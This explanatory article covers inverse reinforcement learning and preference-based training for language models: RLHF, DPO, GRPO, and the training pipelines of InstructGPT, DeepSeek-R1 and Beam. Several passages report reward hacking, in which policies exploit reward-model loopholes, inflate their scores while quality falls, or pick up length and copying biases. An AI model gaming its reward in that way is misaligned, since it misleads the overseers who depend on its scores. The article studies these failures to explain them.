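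Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early methods for inferring a goal from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward function explains a person's behaviour if, in every situation, the person's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would. Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that meet this condition for a given policy. Many do, so their algorithms choose one under which the observed behaviour earns much more reward than the alternatives. Unlike copying, this produces an explicit goal, which a planner can pursue in situations missing from the recordings.

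Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit something. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations, counting later occurrences for less.
2. Start with any policy and measure its features in the same way.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
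4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible under those weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no set of weights gives the demonstrator a meaningful advantage.

This method can succeed without finding the right weight for each feature of the demonstrator's behavior. If two drivers spend the same time in each lane and have the same number of collisions, any weighted sum of these features gives them the same score. A policy that matches the demonstrator's features therefore does about as well by the demonstrator's own standards, whatever weights the demonstrator uses. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of possible situations. In tests on a simulated grid, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator's action in each square.

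Abbeel and Ng also recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles on a simulated highway. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while in the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The method reproduced all five styles. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The method gave collisions a slightly positive weight for this style, 0.009, although the driver was not trying to hit anyone.

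Many policies, or mixtures of them, can have the same average features, so matching those averages doesn't determine which policy to use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the most random distribution over whole paths that still matches the demonstrator's features. This adds no preferences beyond those the features require. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(reward), so two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Training starts with some weights, calculates how often each feature would occur under them, and raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the demonstrations, repeating these steps until the frequencies match.

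They applied the method to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The features were road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.7% for the best of the other inverse methods and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Unlike a copied set of turns, the learned preferences can be used for any destination, and they can help predict where a driver is going from the first part of a trip.

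Many inverse methods are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to matching how often the demonstrator visits each situation and takes each action there. This suggested a more direct method, in which the policy acts and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. A reinforcement learning step then makes the policy more likely to take actions that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats.

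This method adds practice to copying. The policy experiences the consequences of its own actions during training, so it can be penalised for drifting into situations the demonstrator avoided. In tests on nine simulated control tasks, it usually reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. On a simpler reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The experts in these tests were trained policies, not people. Ho and Ermon report that their method needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it took to train those experts from the true reward.

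Practice can also correct causal confusion, though slowly. De Haan and colleagues found that on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 runs to match what their own method achieved in tens of runs. On the Atari games, adversarial imitation never did better than chance.

If adversarial imitation succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's and gives every action the same score. The policy is then an excellent copy, but the scores provide no useful description of the goal. *Inverse RL* (Toussaint, 2024) describes a later variant that splits the discriminator's score into a reward for the current action and an estimate of future value, so that the reward can be used separately.

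### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it cannot explain why a person chose one action over another. If every outcome has a reward of zero, stopping for a pedestrian and driving on are equally good, so whatever the driver does is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of the options unchanged.

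Observing a person in different circumstances can remove some of the ambiguity about their goal. If a woman goes to the same café every morning, she may want the coffee or the company of a friend who works there. If she still goes when the coffee machine is broken, the friend is the better explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing someone in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity, as long as the person always acts optimally.

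People don't always act optimally, so many methods use a noisy-choice model:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the total future reward the person can expect after action a, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0, the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the best action. The same formula is also the usual model of how people compare two outputs. With two actions, the probability of choosing the better one is

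1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in Q. A gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. The choices reveal only the product of the two numbers. A person who picks the better option 73% of the time may care a lot and choose carelessly, or care half as much and choose twice as reliably.

If β is the same for all of a person's choices, this only rescales the rewards, but it becomes a problem when β varies. Someone who picks the better sandwich 73% of the time and the better surgeon 73% of the time probably cares more about the surgeon, but may find surgeons harder to judge. Researchers often fix β in advance. The action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues used for comparison has no β, which is the same as setting it to 1.

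The formula also gives 73% if β is −1 and the gap is −1. This describes a person who would be happier with the other option but tends to choose against their own wishes. The choices alone can't rule this out, however absurd it sounds.

### Can goals be separated from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this point. They describe a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). A father who loses a game of chess to his daughter may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and chosen his moves well for that purpose.

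For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, since a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. The observer therefore cannot rule out any goal. The usual response in science is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they argue that this doesn't help. Three of the simplest explanations are useless:

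- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation must contain at least that much information, because the behaviour can be computed from it. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more characters of code, so the opposite of a person's real goal is about as simple as the goal itself.

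More data does not solve this problem, because it remains even when the observer knows the person's whole policy. Varied environments don't solve it either. A planner that reverses every reward, when given a reversed reward, produces the same behaviour in every environment as the original planner with the original reward. The café visitor might still hate her friend and be very bad at avoiding people. A system that acts on an inferred goal without any assumptions about the planner could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

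Which explanation is simplest depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds only for languages they consider reasonable. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the useless ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a person's goal requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so they evidently share many of these assumptions. Even modest assumptions can help a lot. For example, requiring β to be above zero rules out a person who systematically chooses against their own wishes. But assuming that mistakes are random can mislead when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times would appear to want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann mention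 an approach that starts from noisy choice and then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

Another response is to avoid settling on a single goal. Toussaint summarises Russell's proposal that machines should infer people's preferences from behaviour while starting out very uncertain about them. This would at least stop a system from acting confidently on one of many possible explanations, though it would not identify the right one.

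How much the ambiguity matters depends on how engineers use the reward. A system that only has to imitate the demonstrator on similar roads needs only to match the demonstrator's features. The middle-lane driver's collision weight had the wrong sign, but this did no harm on such roads because the learned policy hit other cars about as often as the driver did. It could do harm if an engineer reused the weights on a road where the policy had many more chances to hit cars.

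### Inferring rewards for language models

Language models suit inverse reinforcement learning in one respect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that when a model writes text, the reward is the only unknown part of the decision process, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. A robot has to move or run a simulator to find out what an action does, while a language model can practise by writing. But most tasks have no rule for scoring the result, so the reward has to come from data.

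Recent work has applied inverse reinforcement learning to reasoning, where the demonstrations are worked solutions. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for the steps of an expert's reasoning instead of training the model to reproduce them. They do this because models trained to copy tend to do poorly in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

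*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses an adversarial method closer to that of Ho and Ermon. One model produces an answer, and a critic tries to tell it from an expert's. Both write out their reasoning and learn by reinforcement learning. The method needs only questions with expert answers, not a program to check whether new answers are correct, so it could be used in subjects where nobody can write such a program. The critic's score still measures how closely an answer resembles an expert's. If expert answers happened to be longer, the critic could learn to reward length, much as the driving policy learned to follow the brake light.

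According to the same paper, Sun and van der Schaar showed that a classifier trained in this way can also choose among finished answers. The language model writes several, and the system keeps the one the classifier scores highest. This uses the inferred reward without training the language model further.

*rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from an expert model's solutions. It acknowledges that a learner could get a nearly optimal policy directly from the solutions, but argues that a separate reward is still useful because engineers can change it. If the expert's reasoning is correct but long-winded, they can add a penalty for length to train a model that reasons more briefly. They can also add a reward for types of question that the expert handles badly. The expert here was itself trained on some reward, so there is a definite reward to recover, but a person writing a solution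 may have had several aims at once, such as being correct, finishing quickly and impressing the reader.

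## How do demonstrations differ from preferences as a training signal?

Few people could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. A preference is a judgement of this kind. It gives the model nothing to copy, so training on preferences takes more steps than behaviour cloning.

### From a choice to a score

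The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a language model, it usually works like this:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, so that its answers are at least reasonable.
2. Sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.
3. Do this for thousands of prompts, and train a reward model to predict the choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
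5. If the budget allows, collect comparisons of the new model's answers and return to step 3.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β set to 1. A gap of 1 between the scores again gives a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-scored answer, and gaps of 2 and 3 give 88% and 95%. Liu and colleagues point out that people's choices depend only on the gap. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad.

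The reward model learns by minimising the log loss, as in behaviour cloning, but it predicts which of two answers the person chose. If the model scores answer A one point higher than answer B and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step changes the two scores by a larger amount. Engineers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer.

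In the reinforcement learning step, the quantity to maximise is

r(answer) − τ × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

where π_start is the model before this step and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.05, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.15 points. The penalty discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. It also keeps the answers fairly similar to those the reward model saw in training, since its scores for very different answers may be meaningless.

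Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any score r, the policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Any policy therefore implies a score for each answer, equal to τ × log(π/π_start) plus a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts the implied scores into that formula and trains the language model directly on the human choices, without sampling new answers during training. With τ = 0.1, a score difference of 1 means that training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by about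 22,000. Over a 100-token answer, raising each token's probability by 10.5% is enough to produce this change.

### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first showed that this approach could work with large neural networks. The people giving feedback, mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. The policy trained on the reward model's scores while the choices were still coming in, so people could judge its latest behaviour, though they saw less than 1% of what it did.

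On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons of short clips gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

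No ready-made reward existed for the backflip. The researchers compared the clips themselves, and after 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good each one was.

Judging can also be difficult, especially when the output is text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained paid labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Recognising a good summary is probably easier than writing one, but people still disagree about which summary is good. On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the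 researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

### How much does one label tell the model?

A choice between two options provides at most one bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* accordingly reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback to train. (The labellers could also call two clips equal, which raises the maximum a little.) Mistakes reduce the information. If two outputs are equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks correctly 77% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.22 bits about which is better.

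Demonstrations can carry far more information than preference comparisons. In the Atari experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a player had 18 possible actions and the system recorded 15 decisions a second. An hour of play could in principle contain about 225,000 bits, while an hour of comparisons would contain 750 at the rate the researchers assumed. The real figure for play is much lower, because a player who is moving left will usually still be moving left a fifteenth of a second later.

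Much of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to quality, but the log loss treats it all the same way. Training on a 300-token answer therefore teaches the model a good deal about one writer's phrasing. A comparison between two answers provides less than one bit of information, but that information is about which answer is better.

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and preferences on nine Atari games. An expert game tester recorded a few games of each, and the policy started by copying them. It then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had earned more points, so the results mostly reflect a very consistent judge.

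Combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, it also beat the tester. The tester's average Pong score was −8, a loss, while the trained policy scored about 19. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, training on comparisons alone achieved nothing. The player has to get through a long series of traps before scoring any points, and a policy that starts at random almost never does. Two clips of it failing are equally bad, so choosing between them provides almost no information. The demonstrations that helped the policy start making progress lasted about 20 minutes, while the full set of comparisons would have taken a person about nine hours.

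But demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester played worse than the policy could learn to. They also hurt performance in Breakout when the researchers used the recordings to train the reward model too, by automatically marking clips of the tester as better than early clips of the policy. The tester had never used the best strategy, which is to knock a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

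### What do the two signals cost?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips took people about 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Text takes much longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours, or at least about two minutes each. Reinforcement learning on their larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for a day.

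A demonstration takes more skill and time to produce than a preference judgment, but training on demonstrations needs no reward model and no sampling of new answers. Which signal takes fewer resources overall depends on the task, and the early experiments did not settle the question even for summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from their models with those the Reddit posters had written themselves. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that only imitated the posters. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between preference training and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of the preference-trained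 model of that size to the posters' about 65% of the time.

Beating these demonstrations is less impressive than it may sound, because they were summaries that people had written quickly at the end of a Reddit post. A fairer test would have been to spend the same money on careful summaries by trained writers and fine-tune a model on those, but the researchers say they could not afford to. Their result shows that training on preferences can make a model's summaries better than mediocre demonstrations, but not whether preferences are a better use of money than good demonstrations. OpenAI later used both signals to train InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions.

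### Copying errors and gamed scores

Demonstrations and preferences tend to fail in different ways as training signals. A policy trained to copy demonstrations typically fails through compounding error, in which small mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. With preferences, the policy trains on its own behaviour, so it gets feedback on the situations it reaches. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring outputs, including any that the reward model overrates.

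Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against a reward model, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. At first the summaries improved. As the policies moved further away, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. The reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries, so its scores were unreliable for the unusual ones that optimisation produced.

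Ibarz and colleagues saw the same problem when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the policy found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its real score collapsed. The loopholes didn't persist when the judge kept providing comparisons during training, because the judge could mark down a loophole soon after the policy began to use it. Christiano and colleagues similarly found that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies.

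Collecting more comparisons cannot fix a score that accurately reflects the wrong judgement. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers asked labellers only to make sure that summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the original, which are hard to fault on accuracy, and the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. When people judged Pong clips for Ibarz and colleagues, they favoured those in which the paddle hit the ball, so the policy sometimes let a ball go by because the restart gave it an easy hit.

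### Two choices from different menus

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating demonstrations and preferences as the same kind of evidence. In both, a person picks from a set of options, and the noisy-choice formula gives the probability of each pick, with the option's reward in place of Q.

A person comparing two outputs chooses between them, while a person giving a demonstration chooses among all the things they could have done. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the options are all possible paths, it becomes the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues used to model taxi drivers.

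Suppose there are ten routes across a room, and one of them is better than the other nine by 1 unit of reward. At β = 1, a person comparing the best route with one of the others picks it 73% of the time, but the same person asked for a demonstration takes it only 23% of the time. At β = 5, the person picks the best route in 99% of comparisons and takes it in 94% of demonstrations. A fairly careless person is therefore much more useful as a judge than as a demonstrator. With a careful person, one demonstration replaces nine comparisons, because it implies that the chosen route is at least as good as each of the others.

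Demonstrations and preferences also provide different information. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, and both paths end at the goal, the choice shows that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

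Inferring what a person prefers from a demonstration depends on knowing what else they could have done. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but in a demonstration the learner has to assume them. If the person didn't know about a shortcut through the kitchen, a robot that includes it among the options will conclude that the person dislikes the kitchen. Jeon and colleagues accept this risk because a demonstration lets a person search through more options than anyone could display. They also interpret other behaviour as a choice among options. Switching a robot off, for instance, is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, so it is evidence that what the robot was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

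They also simulated a learner that could request either demonstrations or comparisons, on grids of 25 by 25 squares where the reward depended on each square's colour. At each turn, it selected whichever signal was expected to rule out more possible rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons became better once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward. This matches the order that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand, and the order of steps in RLHF. However, unlike real demonstrators, the simulated person never made a mistake.

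### If the reward model adds no information, why does it help?

Training a reward model on human comparisons, and then training a language model on its scores, has usually worked better in practice than training the language model on the comparisons directly, as DPO does. This is surprising because the second stage adds no new information from people and may lose some of what the comparisons contained. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

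They first proved that using a reward model makes no difference under ideal conditions. If the reward model can represent exactly the same set of scores that the possible policies imply, and training always finds the best solution, both methods arrive at the same policy, regardless of the amount of data. They proved something similar for demonstrations. A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as preferable to an answer the model has just written. In a simple version of SPIN, the average training step is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, so the model's own answers add nothing.

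The experiments did not match the theory. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts with two methods, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. The first method applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. The second sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less human data. A round of the second method even improved models that had already been trained with the first on the same comparisons.

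Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the benefit. The number of training steps was the same, so extra training could not be the reason. Having the reward model rank summaries for nearly three times as many posts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that more fresh text alone makes learning easier. The benefit also remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so it did not depend on the reward model having more varied data.

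One explanation is that judging an output can be easier than producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, whereas producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complex ones, as they often seem to, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

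DPO doesn't get this benefit, even though it also implies a score for each answer. That score is a sum of one term per token, and the right term for a token depends on everything that might follow it, so learning the terms amounts to learning how to write the answer. The theorem still holds, but it compares only the solutions that perfect training would find, not the number of examples each method needs to get near them.

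Some of the evidence fits this account well. Reward models that scored whole summaries predicted unseen preferences better than those that added up a score for each token. A reward model much smaller than the language model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries does not take a large network.

Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than producing, so the advantage should disappear. When the task was to summarise each post in two words, the win rate improved by only about 1 point. In the second task, they replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward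 model gave no improvement on this task.

Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to improve on another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the human summary it was supposed to compare against, so its scores may have been too poor to teach the language model anything. All the experiments used summarisation. GPT-4o judged most of them, and it also wrote and ranked the summaries in the two-word test. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

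If they are right, the best training signal depends on how much easier it is for a person to judge an answer than to write one. When a person can write the ideal answer as easily as recognise it, a reward model adds little. They expect a reward model to help more on long tasks that need planning, such as extended conversations, but they did not test any.

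## What do demonstrations do in the training of a language model today?

People wrote the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in early 2022. In the pipelines that companies described in their 2026 training reports, language models write nearly all of the demonstrations, and most of the pipelines then use reinforcement learning. People still contribute a good deal to training, but mostly in ways other than writing demonstrations.

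### InstructGPT and its labellers

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a pretrained model that wrote fluently but often ignored what its users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained GPT-3 in the three usual stages of RLHF:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used answers that the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts.
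2. The reward model used the contractors' rankings of several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

At first the contractors had to write the prompts as well as the answers, because people seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI trained a model on those answers and let customers try it on a test page. The customers' requests became the main source of later prompts. In nearly half of those requests, they asked the model to write something new, such as a short story.

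The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). It still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and sometimes accepted false premises.

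Much of the improvement came from training after the demonstrations. The full InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a model trained on the demonstrations alone. But the demonstration-only model still beat versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Those versions won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against it. The contractors' demonstrations were useful partly because they matched what people wanted from the model, whereas the academic tasks were often classification or short question answering, which customers seldom asked for.

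### Does fine-tuning teach form or knowledge?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that far fewer demonstrations could be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. About 750 examples came from question-and-answer forums and similar sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer to be as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. With a smaller model, using sixteen times as many forum answers did not improve the ratings.

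The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens, roughly one for every two million tokens of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, the pretrained model that follows a question with four more questions already has the knowledge needed to answer, and the demonstrations train it to respond with an answer.

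Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported evidence for a similar view in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, a far stronger model. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the ChatGPT answers covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowdworkers often missed the models' errors. Starting from a better pretrained model helped more than training on more ChatGPT answers.

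Both studies measured success by ratings of chat answers, which depend heavily on style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. A handful of examples taught a model the right style for mathematics, but its accuracy kept rising as they added more. The improvement followed a power law, which means each doubling of the examples removed a similar fraction of the remaining errors. They found the same pattern in coding and instruction following.

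Models have since gained a lot of measurable ability by copying worked solutions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with long reasoning written out by a Google model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 27% to 50%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned another model of that size on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. The fine-tuned model scored 73% on the same competition.

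These results contradict the LIMA view only in part. A model that improves this much from 1,000 examples probably had most of the mathematics already, and learned from the examples to work through a problem at length and check its steps. That is more than style, since it changes which problems the model can solve, but it isn't new knowledge. The type of demonstration also matters. A chat answer often gives only a conclusion, which a weaker model may be unable to reach, while a worked solution breaks the problem into steps that are each easier to predict.

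### What DeepSeek-R1 learned without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn to reason with no demonstrations after pretraining. It trained a pretrained model directly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the requested format. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps, although nobody had shown it an example of this.

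The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which many later models also use. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. In the form that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, each attempt's weight is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

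Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as with comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero could learn without demonstrations because its pretrained model already solved some of the problems, and the pretraining text includes many worked solutions that people wrote.

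R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which is unsurprising because the reward depended on the answer and its format. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on several thousand long, readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. Models, including R1-Zero, wrote most of these solutions, and human annotators cleaned them up. DeepSeek then used the improved model to write reasoning examples and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other subjects, and fine-tuned again before a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. The demonstrations made the model usable and gave it a better start, but R1-Zero had already made most of the gain in mathematics without them.

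### How Reflection trained Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American company Reflection, describes a recent example of such a pipeline in detail. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Reflection designed it mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Reflection pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, trained it further on code, science and long documents, and then trained two separate experts and merged them.

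The agentic expert learned to write software, use a terminal, search the web, solve scientific problems and produce professional documents. The alignment expert learned to hold conversations, follow instructions, stay accurate and refuse dangerous requests. Each went through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

For the agentic expert, an earlier version of Beam wrote the demonstrations by attempting some of the tasks that would later appear in reinforcement learning. Reflection kept the attempts that passed its checks for correctness and quality. Their main purpose was to teach the format of a conversation, the syntax for calling tools and a way of reasoning before answering. The alignment expert needed a broader set:

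| Demonstrations | Share of examples | Share of tokens | What they consist of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, science and terminal work, shared with the agentic expert | 58.0% | 56.2% | Mostly successful attempts by an earlier Beam |
| Working with users and tools | 17.3% | 10.0% | Open collections, and model attempts that earned full reward |
| Long conversations | 15.1% | 24.5% | Real users' opening messages, continued by a simulated user and a model |
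| Questions about long documents | 3.8% | 8.6% | The best of several answers from an open-weight model |
| Instructions that change during a conversation | 2.8% | 0.5% | Generated conversations with a successful last answer |
| Safety | 1.6% | 0.2% | Harmful requests, attempts to get round the rules, and harmless requests a model might wrongly refuse |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.9% | 0.03% | Answers from an earlier Beam |
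| The model's identity | 0.5% | 0.01% | Handwritten and generated examples |

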